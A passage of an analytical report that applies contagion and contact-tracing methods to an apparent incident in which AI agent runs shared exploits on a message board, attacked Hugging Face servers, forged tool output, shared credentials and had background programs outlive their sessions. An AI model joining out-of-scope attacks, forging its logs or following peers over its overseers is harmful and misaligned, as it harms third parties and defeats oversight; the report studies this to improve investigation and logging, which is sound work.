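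The direction of reading is not reliable evidence of influence. If run A read B's posts but B never read A's, influence could only go from B to A, so it should make A follow B more closely than B follows A. Shalizi and Thomas found the same difference without any influence when they simulated 400 people whose behavior depended only on a hidden trait. In about 77% of 5,000 simulations, the estimates differed in the direction expected from influence.

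Shared weights make the problem worse, because two runs may find the same step independently while the log makes it look as if one followed the other. Unlike researchers studying friendships, however, a lab can check for this by running more copies of the same model on the same tasks without any shared channel and counting how many still find the exploit.

*Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) distinguishes the problem of shared surroundings, like the collapsing bridge, from that of similarity. The July records may contain an example of shared surroundings. METR found large waves of container resets late on July 10 and early on July 11, a few hours before hundreds of runs joined the attack on Hugging Face. A run that had lost its recent memory may have gone back to the board, so the resets could have increased exposure in many runs at once. METR does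 not connect the two events, and they may be unrelated, but an analysis of the jump in participation should record which runs had just restarted.

Unread messages can help test whether reading posts leads agents to adopt an exploit. Shalizi and Thomas describe a method that compares the apparent influence of a person's contact with that of an equally similar person who could not have influenced them. For agents, the comparison group could be authors whose posts a run never opened. If the number of these authors predicts adoption as well as the number whose posts the run read, something other than reading explains the correlation.

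### Simple contagions that imitate reinforcement

Even when agents do influence one another, simple contagion can look complex. Suppose an attack requires both a credential and a method, and half the authors on a board post the credential while the other half post the method. A run that has read one author cannot join. After two authors it has a 50% chance of having both items, after three 75%, and after four 88%. The chance of joining therefore jumps at the second author, which could be mistaken for the effect of a second endorsement, although one exposure was enough to pass on each item.

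Hébert-Dufresne, Scarpino and Young (2019), in *Interacting contagions are indistinguishable from social reinforcement*, prove a general version of this for populations that mix evenly. In their model, people who carry two infections pass on the first one more readily. If β₁ is its normal transmission rate, m is the multiplier for people with both infections, and c is the share of its carriers who also have the second infection, the average rate is

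β = β₁(1 − c + mc)

With a multiplier of 7, the average rate is 1.6 times normal when 10% of carriers have both infections, and 4 times normal when half do. An investigator who tracks only the first infection will see it become more infectious as it spreads, which would also happen under reinforcement. Even perfect case counts cannot separate the two explanations. Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues also simulated contagions on known contact networks. Knowing the network let them distinguish both processes from ordinary simple contagion, but not from each other.

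Hébert-Dufresne, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *One pathogen does not an epidemic make*, call the division into simple and complex contagion a false dichotomy, because contagions almost always interact. The distinction is easier to defend for agents, because a transcript can show whether an agent already had the required credential when it read the exploit method, whereas researchers who follow a rumor rarely know what else its audience has heard.

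*Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings* (2023) examines how differences between channels can cause a similar error. Suppose a post converts 5% of the runs that read it on a general list and 30% of those that read it in a folder for one project, however many posts they have read before. If 90% of the runs reading their first post are on the general list, and 90% of those reading their third are in the folder, the pooled conversion rates are 7.5% for the first post and 27.5% for the third. The rate more than triples without any reinforcement. Comparing runs within one channel removes this error.

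Runs may also respond to the state of the whole board rather than to particular participants. In *Network localization governs social contagion dynamics with macro-level reinforcement*, the chance of transmission is β + fR/N, where R/N is the share of the population that has adopted and f is the strength of the feedback. On a board, this share grows along with the number of participants a run has read about. Investigators can partly separate the two effects by comparing runs that had read the same number of authors at different stages of the spread.

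### What the order of adoption reveals

The order in which members adopt is another clue. In a simple contagion, well-connected members tend to catch it early because they meet more carriers. In a threshold model like Watts's, they may adopt late because each adopter is a smaller fraction of their contacts.

Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, simulated contagions on records of real interactions, including some from a workplace and a hospital. They correlated the order of infection with each person's number of contacts. In the workplace data, this correlation alone separated threshold contagion from the other kinds with a score of 0.95, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. A classifier that used several such correlations was still more than 70% accurate with data on only a random 20% of people.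 It was less accurate with data on only the first people infected, which is what investigators have early in an outbreak.

The method depends on people having different contacts, but any run could list every message on the July board. The nearest equivalent to a run's contacts is the number of authors it was reading per hour before the exploit appeared. But if runs join after seeing a certain number of participants, rather than a certain fraction of the authors they read, the heaviest readers will reach that number first, so heavy readers joining early would be compatible with both simple and complex contagion.

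*Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (Andres, Ódor and colleagues, 2024) tests whether adoptions can be classified one at a time, using only the records of a person and their contacts. In the simulations, each person could adopt through simple contagion, through a threshold or spontaneously. One method was right 87% of the time when given the strength of each process and 69% when it had to estimate those strengths, compared with 33% for guessing. The processes were hardest to separate when one contact was enough to cause adoption, because a very infectious simple contagion and a very low threshold leave the same record.

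On real data, the classifications depended heavily on the method. Andres and colleagues examined 6,274 cases in which Twitter users adopted hashtags of the French Yellow Vest protests. One classifier labeled 71% of them simple contagion and 6% spontaneous, while another labeled 15% simple and 79% spontaneous. One difficulty is the delay between deciding to use a hashtag and posting it. A user convinced by the first tweet may read ten more before posting, and will then appear to have needed eleven. A classifier that allowed for this delay labeled most cases simple, but that result can't be checked because nobody knows why these users adopted the hashtags.

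### Counting exposures directly

Agent transcripts allow a more direct test, because they can show what a run read and how it reasoned before acting.

1. Choose a case definition, and follow each run from the moment it first reads about the exploit.
2. Count the distinct authors whose posts about the exploit the run reads. Stop when its reasoning commits to using the exploit, because later posts did not cause that decision.
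3. For each count k, take the runs that reach k authors without having adopted, and calculate the share that adopt before they read another author. This share is the hazard at k.
4. Compare the hazards. If they all equal p, the share of runs that have adopted after k authors is 1 − (1 − p)^k, as simple contagion predicts. If they rise with k, the runs are responding to reinforcement or to something that imitates it.

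In the following two invented examples, 1,000 runs keep reading until they adopt or have read four authors. In both, 590 runs adopt.

| Distinct authors read | Simple: not yet adopted | Simple: then adopt | Hazard | Complex: not yet adopted | Complex: then adopt | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| 2 | 800 | 160 | 20% | 980 | 98 | 10% |
| 3 | 640 | 128 | 20% | 882 | 265 | 30% |
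| 4 | 512 | 102 | 20% | 617 | 207 | 34% |

Studying only the adopters would be misleading. In the simple contagion, counting the runs that read a post and did not adopt shows that the first author was as persuasive as the fourth. But 390 of the 590 adopters (66%) had read at least two authors, which by itself could suggest that most runs needed a second source. Runs that exit without adopting therefore have to stay in the calculation until they exit.

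A flat hazard does not quite prove simple contagion, because mild reinforcement could cancel out the decline caused by differences in agents' receptiveness. A rising hazard is stronger evidence of complex contagion, because those differences tend to lower the hazard.

Investigators also need to separate the effect of repeated posts from the effect of distinct authors. The number of sources matters if one post by each of three authors has a larger effect than three equally informative posts by one author. Investigators also need to check whether each run reproduced the result, which adds new evidence, or only forwarded someone else's code.

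METR assembled part of the data for such a test by matching messages to the runs that wrote and read them. But it kept at most ten important reads from each context window, and counted a read only if the run had reacted to the message. The resulting data is suitable for tracing how ideas spread, but it omits the posts that runs ignored, so a hazard estimated from it would be far too high.

### Replaying the decision

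An experiment could settle what the records leave open. In a sealed environment with an imitation of the target, researchers would restore a run to the point just before it joined an attack and edit the board it reads. Each version of the board would show a different number of participants (zero, one, three, ten or a hundred) but the same exploit and the same proof that it works. Every version would start from the same run, with the same task and history, so similarity could not explain a difference in the results.

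The researchers could also vary whether the replay includes a reproduction of the exploit and whether it includes a direct assignment. Combining these two conditions with five different numbers of participants gives 20 versions. Running each version 100 times would take 2,000 replays from a single starting point. If the true participation rate were 50%, the measured rate would usually fall between 40% and 60%, which is precise enough to detect a large threshold effect. Further versions could compare ten posts by one participant with one post by each of ten participants.

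Banerjee and Moghaddas ran a simpler experiment of this kind, varying the number of peers who accepted a weather forecast. Running one for the July attack would be harder because the internal research model is no longer available, and GPT-5.6 Sol may respond to peers differently. An agent might also detect that the board is artificial and act more cautiously.

### The jump of July 11

Participation in the Hugging Face attack rose from about 20% to over 90% of runs on the board after one run confirmed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server and another reproduced the method. If both figures apply to the 533 runs that were on the board well before the attack, participation rose from about 107 runs to at least 480.

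Something that changed that morning must explain this rise, such as the number of participating peers, the expected payoff or the number of assignments from coordinators. New arrivals can't explain it, because these runs were already on the board, and neither can permanent differences between runs, since the same runs changed their behavior.

Simple contagion could also produce a jump this large, so its size does not favor a threshold. For participation to rise from 20% to 90%, seven in eight of the runs that had not yet joined had to do so. Under simple contagion, this would happen if each of those runs had three exposures, each with a 50% chance of making it join, or thirty exposures with a chance of just under 7% each. By the afternoon, about 60% of the board's messages and files concerned the attack, so a run could have reached thirty exposures quickly.

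The best evidence for a change in payoff comes from the previous day. Working Hugging Face credentials had been on the board since the morning of July 10, and by the next morning about a fifth of the runs were taking part. That would be around a hundred peers, far more than a run with a low threshold would need to see. Yet most runs stayed out until the file-reading exploit gave them a realistic way into Hugging Face's internal systems. The run that first organized the response judged the exploit more important than its own project, which was to insert code into the scorer. This argument is weaker than it could be because METR's definition of participation includes searching for exposed credentials, and nobody has published how many participants the other runs could see.

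METR's AI analysts tagged the motives of 100 runs that joined in the busiest hour, between about 08:00 and 09:00 UTC, and these tags also favor payoff as the reason for joining. Each run could have several tags.

| Reason for joining | Runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
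| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment by another agent, or division of labor | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The three most common reasons all concern what the attack might yield. There is no separate tag for joining because others had joined. Agents may have given that reason in few runs, or the analysts may have included it under another tag, such as helping peers. The tags are rough, and an agent's stated reasons may omit some of what influenced it.

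Coordinators probably account for a minority of the joiners. Only a quarter of the joiners had the assignment tag, which also covers runs that took up part of a shared job without orders. The run that executed the first command on a Hugging Face server became an important coordinator only after 16:00, about seven hours after joining peaked.

The most direct evidence for reinforcement is the reasoning of a run that recognized the attack as out of scope: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Anderson cites similar reasoning as a sign that misbehavior spread from agent to agent. This run cited its peers as a justification, but it also cited the impossible task. The word "continue" suggests that it had already joined, so the quotation is better evidence of why it stayed in the attack than of why it joined.

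METR also describes a run that refused to take part. It came across malicious datasets on Hugging Face, guessed that another agent controlled the account, and decided to avoid what it called malicious activity. It seems to have been thinking about one other agent rather than many, as we would expect if it had not reached its threshold. But the record could look the same if the run would have refused no matter how many other agents took part.

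### A staged answer

The July evidence fits a two-stage process in which learning about an exploit is a simple contagion and joining an attack outside the run's task may be a complex one. On July 11, the higher payoff could have led most runs to consider joining, and seeing others take part could have persuaded those that hesitated.

The second stage is much less certain than the first. Legitimacy did not always depend on how many runs agreed. One run considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the board for consent. It dropped the idea after a single run objected that the email would be social engineering. A single approval may likewise be enough to start an action.

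The timing of the attack is also consistent with both simple and complex contagion. The file-reading exploit worked at about 04:40, participation began to climb quickly at around 06:00, and the busiest hour for joining started at about 08:00. Runs may have waited for others to join first, or they may have been finishing other work before checking the board again. If payoff alone drove them, runs that read the reproduced exploit early, when few others had joined, should have joined as readily as those that read it later, but if reinforcement mattered, the later readers should have joined more readily.

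The mass shutdown early on July 12 was closer to an experiment, because an outside process probably removed many participants at once. If runs depended on their peers' example, the remaining runs should have become less active. They might still have continued, since *Macro-level reinforcement tunes the transition order of reversible social contagion* (2026) finds that a behavior can decline along a different path from the one by which it spread. Activity did fall, but METR attributes this partly to the attack producing nothing useful about the scorer. The old posts also stayed on the board, so runs that had exited could still look like participants.

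METR's report does not show how many participants each run had read about when it joined, or how long after reading the exploit it joined. Outsiders need these figures to test the staged account. The most informative runs would be those that had been on the board for hours and did not quickly join, of which there were at most about 50. If they had read the same exploit and seen as many participants as the runs that joined, reinforcement would poorly explain why they did not join quickly. The case for a threshold would be much stronger if they had read the exploit but seen few others using it.

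## Contact tracing from agent logs

Investigators need a record of what each run read, and when, to count how many participants it had read about before it joined an attack. Epidemiologists build similar records when they trace food poisoning to a particular dish. *Lesson 6*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, divides a field investigation into thirteen steps, most of which have an equivalent for agent runs.

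| Step in a field investigation | Equivalent for agent runs |
|---|---|
| Establish that there is an outbreak | Compare the number of runs using the exploit with the number expected without a shared channel |
| Verify the diagnosis | Read several transcripts in full and check that the exploit worked as the runs reported |
| Write a case definition | State which action counts, in which runs and between which dates |
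| Find cases systematically | Search the records of every run, including those that raised no alarm |
| Describe the cases by time, place and person | List the cases with their start times, channels, models and tasks |
| Test explanations | Compare what adopters and non-adopters had read |

The CDC defines an outbreak as more cases than expected, and warns that the count can rise because reporting has improved or the population has grown. If a lab doubles the number of runs in a batch, about twice as many may find an exploit even if it doesn't spread between them.

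### Deciding what counts as a case

A case definition combines a clear criterion with limits on time, place and person. For the attack on Hugging Face, a case could be an ExploitGym run that used access to Hugging Face's systems without permission between July 8 and July 13. Investigators of disease grade cases by the strength of the evidence, and the same grades work for runs:

- Suspected: a message or the run's reasoning suggests that it took part.
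- Probable: the run's transcript shows it using the access.
- Confirmed: a record that the run could not alter, such as Hugging Face's own server log, matches the transcript.

Investigators often start with a loose definition to see how far a problem extends, then tighten it when they test explanations. For example, METR's earlier estimates, which used looser criteria, were that around 50% of the runs in its transcripts showed interest in tampering with those transcripts. It later found that at least 20% showed clear interest.

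The case definition must leave out the exposure under study. In CDC's example, investigators who count only illness among people in the west wing of a workplace can't learn whether working there raised their risk. Similarly, if a case is "a run that attacked Hugging Face after reading the board", every case will have read the board by definition.

Grading cases as suspected, probable or confirmed can introduce the same mistake. The guide reproduces a meningitis definition under which a suspected case can be upgraded to probable because the patient is linked to a confirmed one. This is sensible for counting patients during an epidemic, but in a study of contagion it would inflate the number of cases among runs that had contact with other cases.

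### Finding and listing the cases

The cases that raise the alarm are often a small and unrepresentative fraction of the total, so investigators have to look for the rest. Most of METR's transcripts came from a search that selected runs by exposure, meaning contact with the main board. Searching all launched runs for the attack itself would also have found any attackers that never had contact with the board.

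With this much text, an AI model has to do most of the searching, and it returns false matches and misses real ones. When METR searched its transcripts for runs that considered alerting a human, only three to six of the ten hits were genuine. Its search for forged tool output missed some real cases. People therefore need to check a sample of the rejected transcripts as well as the hits.

Investigators then enter the cases in a line listing, an epidemiological table with one row per case. The list below applies the definition above to runs that METR describes. It also includes one run in which the agent declined to take part, because investigators need non-cases for comparison.

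| Run | First relevant act (UTC) | Known exposure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHASEONE10841 | July 9, about 08:00: looked for Hugging Face credentials and asked the board | None known | Suspected |
| 38148c | July 11, about 04:40: read files from a Hugging Face server | Probably an earlier assignment from MARB051 | Probable |
| CURRENT | July 11, after 04:40: reproduced the method | 38148c's result | Probable |
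| MARB051 | July 11, after the reproduction: posted an alert and organized others | CURRENT's reproduction | Suspected |
| JAN183411 | July 11, about 16:00: executed a command on a Hugging Face server | Not reported | Probable |
| Unnamed run | None: avoided what it called malicious activity | Malicious datasets on Hugging Face | Not a case |

None of these cases is confirmed, because METR's two main sources were OpenAI's transcripts and a copy of the message board. Matching the cases to Hugging Face's server logs could confirm some of them. A full list of cases would also give each run's model, task, batch, budget, launch and exit times, and the number of authors whose posts it had read.

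The start times also depend on how participation is defined. Run 38148c found working credentials at about 09:40 on July 10, which would count as participation under METR's broader definition. That would move its start 19 hours earlier, enough to change which other runs could have influenced it.

### The epidemic curve

An epidemic curve shows the number of new cases in each interval of time, and its shape can depend on the length of the interval. Message signing is an example, because the board recorded when each of the 19 signers first posted a public key. Half-hour intervals starting at 07:30 on July 13 had 5, 3, 6, 3 and 2 new signers, which gives two peaks. One-hour intervals starting at 07:00 had 5, 9 and 5, which gives one.

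CDC recommends trying several time intervals for counting cases when the incubation period is unknown. Its example is a Salmonella outbreak after a church fundraiser, which has three peaks when cases are counted in six-hour intervals and one when they are counted daily. An investigator who saw only the half-hourly counts might take the second peak for a second generation of copying, but with 19 signers it could easily be chance.

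When a known disease spreads from a single source, investigators can estimate the time of exposure by counting back the average incubation period from the peak in cases. Hepatitis A has an average incubation period of about a month, so a peak in early November suggests exposure in early October. Agents have no standard incubation period, since one run may try a method within minutes of exposure and another may return to it hours later. But a transcript can show the delay for each run, so investigators can plot cases by time since exposure as well as by clock time.

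Cases far from the rest should be checked carefully, because an unusually early one may be the source of an outbreak, an unrelated case or a mistake in the data. METR found what looked like forged tool output in a transcript estimated to date from before the main board existed. METR now thinks the transcript was out of order, its estimated time was far off, or nothing had been forged.

### A graph of who read whose messages

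An exposure graph has an arrow from the author of each message to every run that read it. Each arrow needs a time and a link to the message, because two runs can influence each other at different stages. MARB051 probably assigned 38148c to look for credentials on July 10, and then changed its own plans on July 11 because of what 38148c had found. A single arrow between the two runs would show only one of these influences.

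An arrow shows only exposure, and a run that acts soon after another has not necessarily copied it. The runs APR05 and JANFE78 posted their first signing keys 1.2 seconds apart. The second very probably did not copy the first, because it would have had to read the post, generate a key and publish it in that time. More likely, both were responding to earlier messages.

METR matched the important messages that runs wrote with those that other runs read. The resulting database contained about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, but the board held only about 70,000 messages and files. Some of the extra messages were duplicates, but METR suspects that more were failed attempts to post. No other run could have read those, so investigators should check that each message reached the board before treating it as a possible source of spread.

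METR also had trouble identifying runs by name. Runs chose their own handles, and at first METR did not know whether a handle always referred to the same run. It thought "PHASEONE" meant a phase of a project, and realized only on its third visit that the word was part of a run's name. On July 13, a run admitted that it had accidentally posted under another run's handle and triggered an action. METR matched messages to transcripts and established that a handle usually referred to one run.

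### Tracing forward and backward

Suppose an investigator has found one run that used an exploit. Forward tracing looks for runs that got the exploit from that run, and backward tracing looks for the run that was its source. After finding the source, the investigator can trace forward again to find other runs that read from the source.

Backward tracing tends to find large spreaders because more adopters lead back to them. Suppose ten authors post an exploit. Nine of them each lead one run to adopt it and the tenth leads eleven, so there are 20 adopters, an average of two per author. An investigator who traces back from a randomly chosen adopter has a 55% chance (11 in 20) of reaching the tenth author. Authors found this way caused 6.5 adoptions on average.

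Endo, Leclerc and colleagues (2021), in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, give the general formula. If the average case causes R further cases, and v is the standard deviation of that number divided by its mean, the average source found by backward tracing caused

R(1 + v²)

In the example, R is 2 and v² is 2.25, which again gives 6.5. If every author caused exactly two adoptions, v would be zero and backward tracing would have no such advantage. A few people cause many of the infections in COVID-19, and Endo and colleagues calculate that, for plausible values, backward tracing finds sources who infected 3 to 10 times as many people as a random case did.

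*The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (Kojaku, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2020) shows that the number of contacts a person has creates a similar bias. Suppose people with two contacts and people with ten are equally common. A disease that follows a random contact is five times as likely to reach someone with ten as someone with two. The chance that backward tracing leads to a person with k contacts is proportional to k(k − 1), so backward tracing is 45 times as likely to find someone with ten contacts as someone with two.

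Investigators often don't know who infected whom. Kojaku and colleagues therefore suggest listing the contacts of every known case and starting with the most frequent ones. For agents, this means counting how many adopters of the exploit had read each author. But an author that everyone reads will head the list whether or not its posts were persuasive, so investigators should also count how many non-adopters had read each author. If 90% of adopters and 90% of non-adopters had read the same coordinator, reading it does not explain who adopted the exploit.

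Kojaku and colleagues extend backward tracing to gatherings, which it finds in much the same way as it finds people with many contacts. A message board resembles a gathering, but tracing every case to the same board of 70,000 items reveals very little. It should be more useful to treat each message or file as a separate gathering of the runs that opened it.

### What backward tracing can establish

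Kojaku and colleagues also concluded that backward tracing is much better at preventing infections, but this conclusion is more doubtful. In *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing*, Juul and Strogatz (2022) accept the statistical bias but object to the simulations behind the conclusion. The simulations let an epidemic run its course and then counted everyone further down the chain from an isolated person as spared infection, although some of them would have caught the disease from someone else.

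When Juul and Strogatz simulated the epidemic and the tracing together, each isolation prevented about one or two infections instead of about twenty. Backward tracing did slightly better than forward tracing if people were equally infectious throughout their illness, and slightly worse if infectiousness peaked around the onset of symptoms.

The objection is stronger for a board where many runs post similar methods. For example, some runs that took assignments from the board founder's successor might otherwise have received similar work from another coordinator. The exposure graph shows the route an exploit took, but not whether the exploit would have spread by another route if that one had been closed.

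A field study at a Belgian university found that tracing backward also takes longer (Raymenants, Geenen et al., 2022, *Empirical evidence on the efficiency of backward contact tracing in COVID-19*). Contact tracers usually ask about the two days before a person's symptoms or test. In this study, they asked about seven days and found 42% more cases. The extra cases were on average 1.8 days further into their infections, so isolating them prevented less transmission. Delay matters less for reconstructing an agent incident, because a run's transcript is still informative after the run ends.

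The length of the tracing period matters for agents as well. *Contact tracing & super-spreaders in the branching-process model* finds that neither forward nor backward tracing alone can handle super-spreading, and recommends tracing far enough back to include the person who infected the known case. METR could not trace practices to the notes that runs exchanged in May because its tracing period began on June 26.

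### How well METR could trace messages

To test whether its set of about 1,300 transcripts was complete, METR took 100 random messages from the board, excluding files, and had an AI agent search for the run that produced each one. The agent found the exact action for 93 of them. It linked six more to a run without finding the action, in some cases because a container reset had erased it or the transcript had been cut short.

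METR concluded from this test that the runs in its dataset wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. That is probably right, although one failure in 100 is also statistically compatible with a share slightly below 95%. The test provides little evidence about runs that read the board without posting, since they have no messages to sample.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. METR looked for entries that showed the real time, for example because the agent had checked the date on its computer, and estimated the times in between by counting entries. If a transcript showed 10:00 at entry 200 and 10:30 at entry 260, the method would date entry 220 to 10:10. But if one action before entry 220 took 20 minutes and the others in that stretch each took the same short time, the correct time would be about 10:23.

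METR tested the method by hiding known times and estimating them from neighboring known times. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst error was about nine hours. The test favored the method, because known times tend to occur close together and METR only tested those with another known time on each side. OpenAI also supplied correct times for 20 actions. METR's times were within seconds for the ten actions where the time appeared in the run, and within a few minutes for the ten where METR had estimated it.

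Errors of this size hardly affect a daily curve, but they matter when one run appears to copy another within minutes. An investigator could repeat the analysis many times, shifting the timestamps at random by plausible amounts, and rely only on links whose order rarely changes.

### The cost of missing cases

METR's first set of about 285 transcripts was much less complete. METR's sample had 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, and it found who wrote only three of them. A more thorough search by OpenAI found who wrote six. OpenAI then checked about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them to the set. After allowing for authors that the search had missed, OpenAI estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of relevant activity.

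A link between two runs is fully visible only if both transcripts are present. If each transcript has an independent 30% chance of being present, only 9% of links are fully visible (0.3 × 0.3), and longer chains are almost never fully visible.

| Share of runs with transcripts | Both ends of a link visible | All three runs in a chain visible | All four runs in a chain visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
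| 90% | 81% | 73% | 66% |
| 95% | 90% | 86% | 81% |

The 9% is only a rough estimate for METR's first set, because the 30% was a share of activity and OpenAI had selected those transcripts for signs of intrusion. The share of visible links was probably higher than 9% between prominent attackers and lower between other runs. The board also preserved messages by authors whose transcripts were missing, so some links were partly visible.

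Missing transcripts can also make copying look like independent discovery. Suppose every adopter copied the exploit from exactly one other run, and the investigator has 30% of the transcripts and no copy of the board. The source will be missing for 70% of the adopters the investigator can see. If the investigator assumes these adopters discovered the exploit themselves, all of them will be misclassified. With 95% of the transcripts, the share misclassified falls to 5%.

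Sampling also makes large spreaders look smaller. If an author led eleven runs to adopt an exploit, a 30% sample would include only about three of them on average.

### Evidence that may be wrong

The final dataset still had gaps because container resets removed recent activity from some transcripts and others ended too early. METR estimates that resets erased 3 to 4% of what the runs did after finding the board, and that its transcripts captured a little over 90% of activity on the board. The two largest waves of resets came shortly before most runs joined the Hugging Face attack, so the records are probably less complete for the period when exposures mattered most.

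About 7% of the transcripts contained forged tool output, so investigators cannot safely treat output as proof of what happened. The actions needed to set up a forgery remained visible in the transcript, so investigators can search for those instead of judging whether each result looks genuine. METR found no large or subtle forgeries but could not rule them out.

Runs may have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on July 20. METR saw runs try to edit or delete messages but never saw one succeed. However, runs had gained administrator access to the board's server before the copy was made. METR had no transcripts from the final break-in, so it could not check whether those runs had altered anything.

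OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the runs' unauthorized messages on the package server, but some runs also exchanged files through an outside service or through datasets on Hugging Face. A run that learned a method from another run elsewhere and later posted it on the board could be mistaken for its inventor.

METR's analysis agents, which ran on one of the models in the attack, made errors. One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another reported differences between two datasets that did not exist. A third described a run that had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent-looking label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR asked another agent to review the episode, it suggested that the third agent might have made the behavior sound worse than it was.

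Future investigators could test their analysis agents by adding transcripts with known answers, including some from deceptive runs, and measuring how many the agents get right. Using a model from another developer would reduce the risk that the analyst shares the attackers' inclinations, but that model would need the same test.

### What logs should record

The gaps in METR's evidence suggest what a lab should record before the next incident.

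| Record | Problem in July |
|---|---|
| A permanent identifier for each run, which the platform assigns and attaches to everything the run writes | Runs chose their own names, and one could post as another |
| The time of every action, from a clock outside the container | METR had to estimate the times |
| Every read of a shared channel, with the content returned | METR recovered only reads that a model had judged important |
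| Separate copies of the command a run requested, the command executed and the result | Runs forged results in their transcripts |
| Activity up to each reset, with the reset marked | Resets erased recent activity |
| Regular copies of shared channels, stored where runs cannot change them | OpenAI erased the first board when it replaced the server, and runs could have altered the second |
| All launches and exits, with the reason for each exit | METR had no comparison group and could not explain the mass shutdown on July 12 |

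Records of reads are the most valuable addition to agent logs for studying contagion. Without them, investigators can't distinguish a run that rejected an exploit from one that never saw it. They are also probably the easiest addition to overlook, because security teams usually want to know what an intruder changed, and reading a message doesn't change anything.

The log should store what the run received, because the same listing may return different messages an hour later. Complete copies should be practical to store. If 1,200 runs each listed a 14-megabyte board a hundred times, the copies would take up about 1.7 terabytes, which fits on one hard drive. These copies show only that a message reached the model, so investigators also need the run's reasoning to see whether the model considered it.

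The runs' own signing scheme shows why the platform should assign identifiers. A signature could prove that two messages were signed with the same key, but nothing tied that key to a particular run. At least one run also acted on a signed message without checking the signature. A lab could issue each run its own credential at launch and have the server add the run's identifier to every message. Since the July runs shared credentials freely, the server should also record which container each request came from.

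Identifiers need to cover background programs that are still active after a run ends. In METR's sample of 100 messages, one came from a background program about three and a half hours after the transcript of the agent that wrote it ended. If the platform had labeled the program with the identifier of the run that started it, investigators could have attributed the message without a search.

Logs are useful only if the incident response doesn't destroy them. The CDC advises field investigators to collect extra information early: "Get it while you can." Copying the old package server before replacing it on July 6 would have preserved the first board's messages without keeping the channel open.

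## Finding where an exploit started

With complete logs, an investigator can trace an exploit back from run to run until the trail ends. People often call the run where it ends "patient zero", but the phrase can refer to at least four different runs.

### Four meanings of "patient zero"

| Term | Meaning | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First discoverer | The run that worked out the exploit before any other | One of at least three runs that seem to have forged tool output before GSTX[big] |
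| *Primary case* | The run that brought the exploit into the population under study | The first run of OpenAI's third model to pick up the stolen signing key on July 19 |
| *Index case* | The first case that investigators notice | The run behind the July 19 alert |
| Source of the version that spread | The run whose message or code the others used | GSTX[big], which posted reusable code for forging tool output |

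The primary case need not have discovered anything. The third model's runs, for example, found their signing key in a cache.

The index case is often a late one. The July 19 alert came 68 days after the first note on OpenAI's package server. If the index case is instead the first time OpenAI noticed runs exchanging messages, it is the one a team observed around May 26. Some researchers use the terms differently. For example, *Individual-based approach to epidemic processes on arbitrary dynamic contact networks* (2015) treats "index case" and "patient zero" as synonyms.

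### Common-source and propagated outbreaks

Some outbreaks have no primary case to find. In a *common-source* outbreak, everyone catches the disease from the same place, such as a contaminated dish, and nobody has to pass it on. If the exposure is brief, the epidemic curve rises steeply to a single peak and falls more slowly, and nearly all cases occur within one incubation period. If the exposure continues, the curve plateaus until someone removes the source.

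In a *propagated* outbreak, each case infects the next. The curve has peaks about one generation apart, which grow taller until susceptible people become scarce. If each run that adopts an exploit leads three others to adopt it two hours later, the successive counts of new adopters are 1, 3, 9 and 27. After a few generations the peaks blur together because some runs act sooner than others.

A *mixed* outbreak starts from a common source and then spreads from person to person, as when wedding guests get food poisoning and infect their families. Its curve usually has a sharp peak followed by smaller waves.

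An impossible task can be a common source of an outbreak. If 50 runs respond to it by independently finding the same exploit, tracing messages between them will not reveal the cause.

The attack on Hugging Face was probably mixed. One post exposed many runs to the exploit for reading files, and some runs then recruited others through direct assignments. The epidemic curve can't confirm this, because the new batches that OpenAI launched on July 10 and 11 could also have produced later peaks.

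### Rumor centrality

Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, asked how well an investigator could find the source of a rumor. The investigator knows who has heard the rumor and who is in contact with whom, but not when anyone heard it. In their model, people who hear the rumor never forget it, and each passes it to every contact after a random delay.

Their method takes each person in turn as the possible source and counts the orders in which the rumor could have reached everyone else. This count is the person's *rumor centrality*, and the person with the highest count is the best guess. If the contacts form a tree, meaning a network without loops, the count for a candidate u is

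R(u) = N! / (product of all the branch sizes)

N is the number of people who have heard the rumor. If u started the rumor, a person's branch is that person and everyone the rumor could reach only through them.

Suppose five runs have adopted an exploit. Run A exchanged messages with B and C, and B also exchanged messages with D and E. If A was the source, A's branch contains all five runs, B's contains three (B, D and E), and the other branches contain one run each. The number of possible adoption orders is 120/(5 × 3), or 8, because C could have adopted the exploit at any point after A, but D and E could have adopted it only after B.

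| Possible source | Branch sizes greater than 1 | Possible orders | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A 5, B 3 | 8 | 29% |
| B | B 5, A 2 | 12 | 43% |
| C | C 5, A 4, B 3 | 2 | 7% |
| D | D 5, B 4, A 2 | 3 | 11% |
| E | E 5, B 4, A 2 | 3 | 11% |

B is the most likely source, but the source is probably one of the other four runs. The probabilities assume that all five runs were equally likely to be the source beforehand, and that every run has the same number of contacts, including those that have not adopted the exploit.

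On a tree, a shortcut to the best guess is to find the person whose removal leaves no connected group with more than half of everyone who has heard the rumor. Removing B leaves A and C together, D alone and E alone, so B is the best guess. If removing someone leaves a group with exactly half, two people tie. *Contagion Source Detection in Epidemic and Infodemic Outbreaks* (2023) describes how the best guess is also the person with the shortest total distance to everybody else, so the method amounts to looking for the middle of the outbreak.

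The simple count can mislead when some people have many more contacts than others. In one of Shah and Zaman's examples, it rates a well-connected person as four times as likely as a neighbor to be the source, when that person is only twice as likely. Among agents, the same error would favor coordinators, which exchange messages with many runs but may have joined late.

### The limits on finding a source

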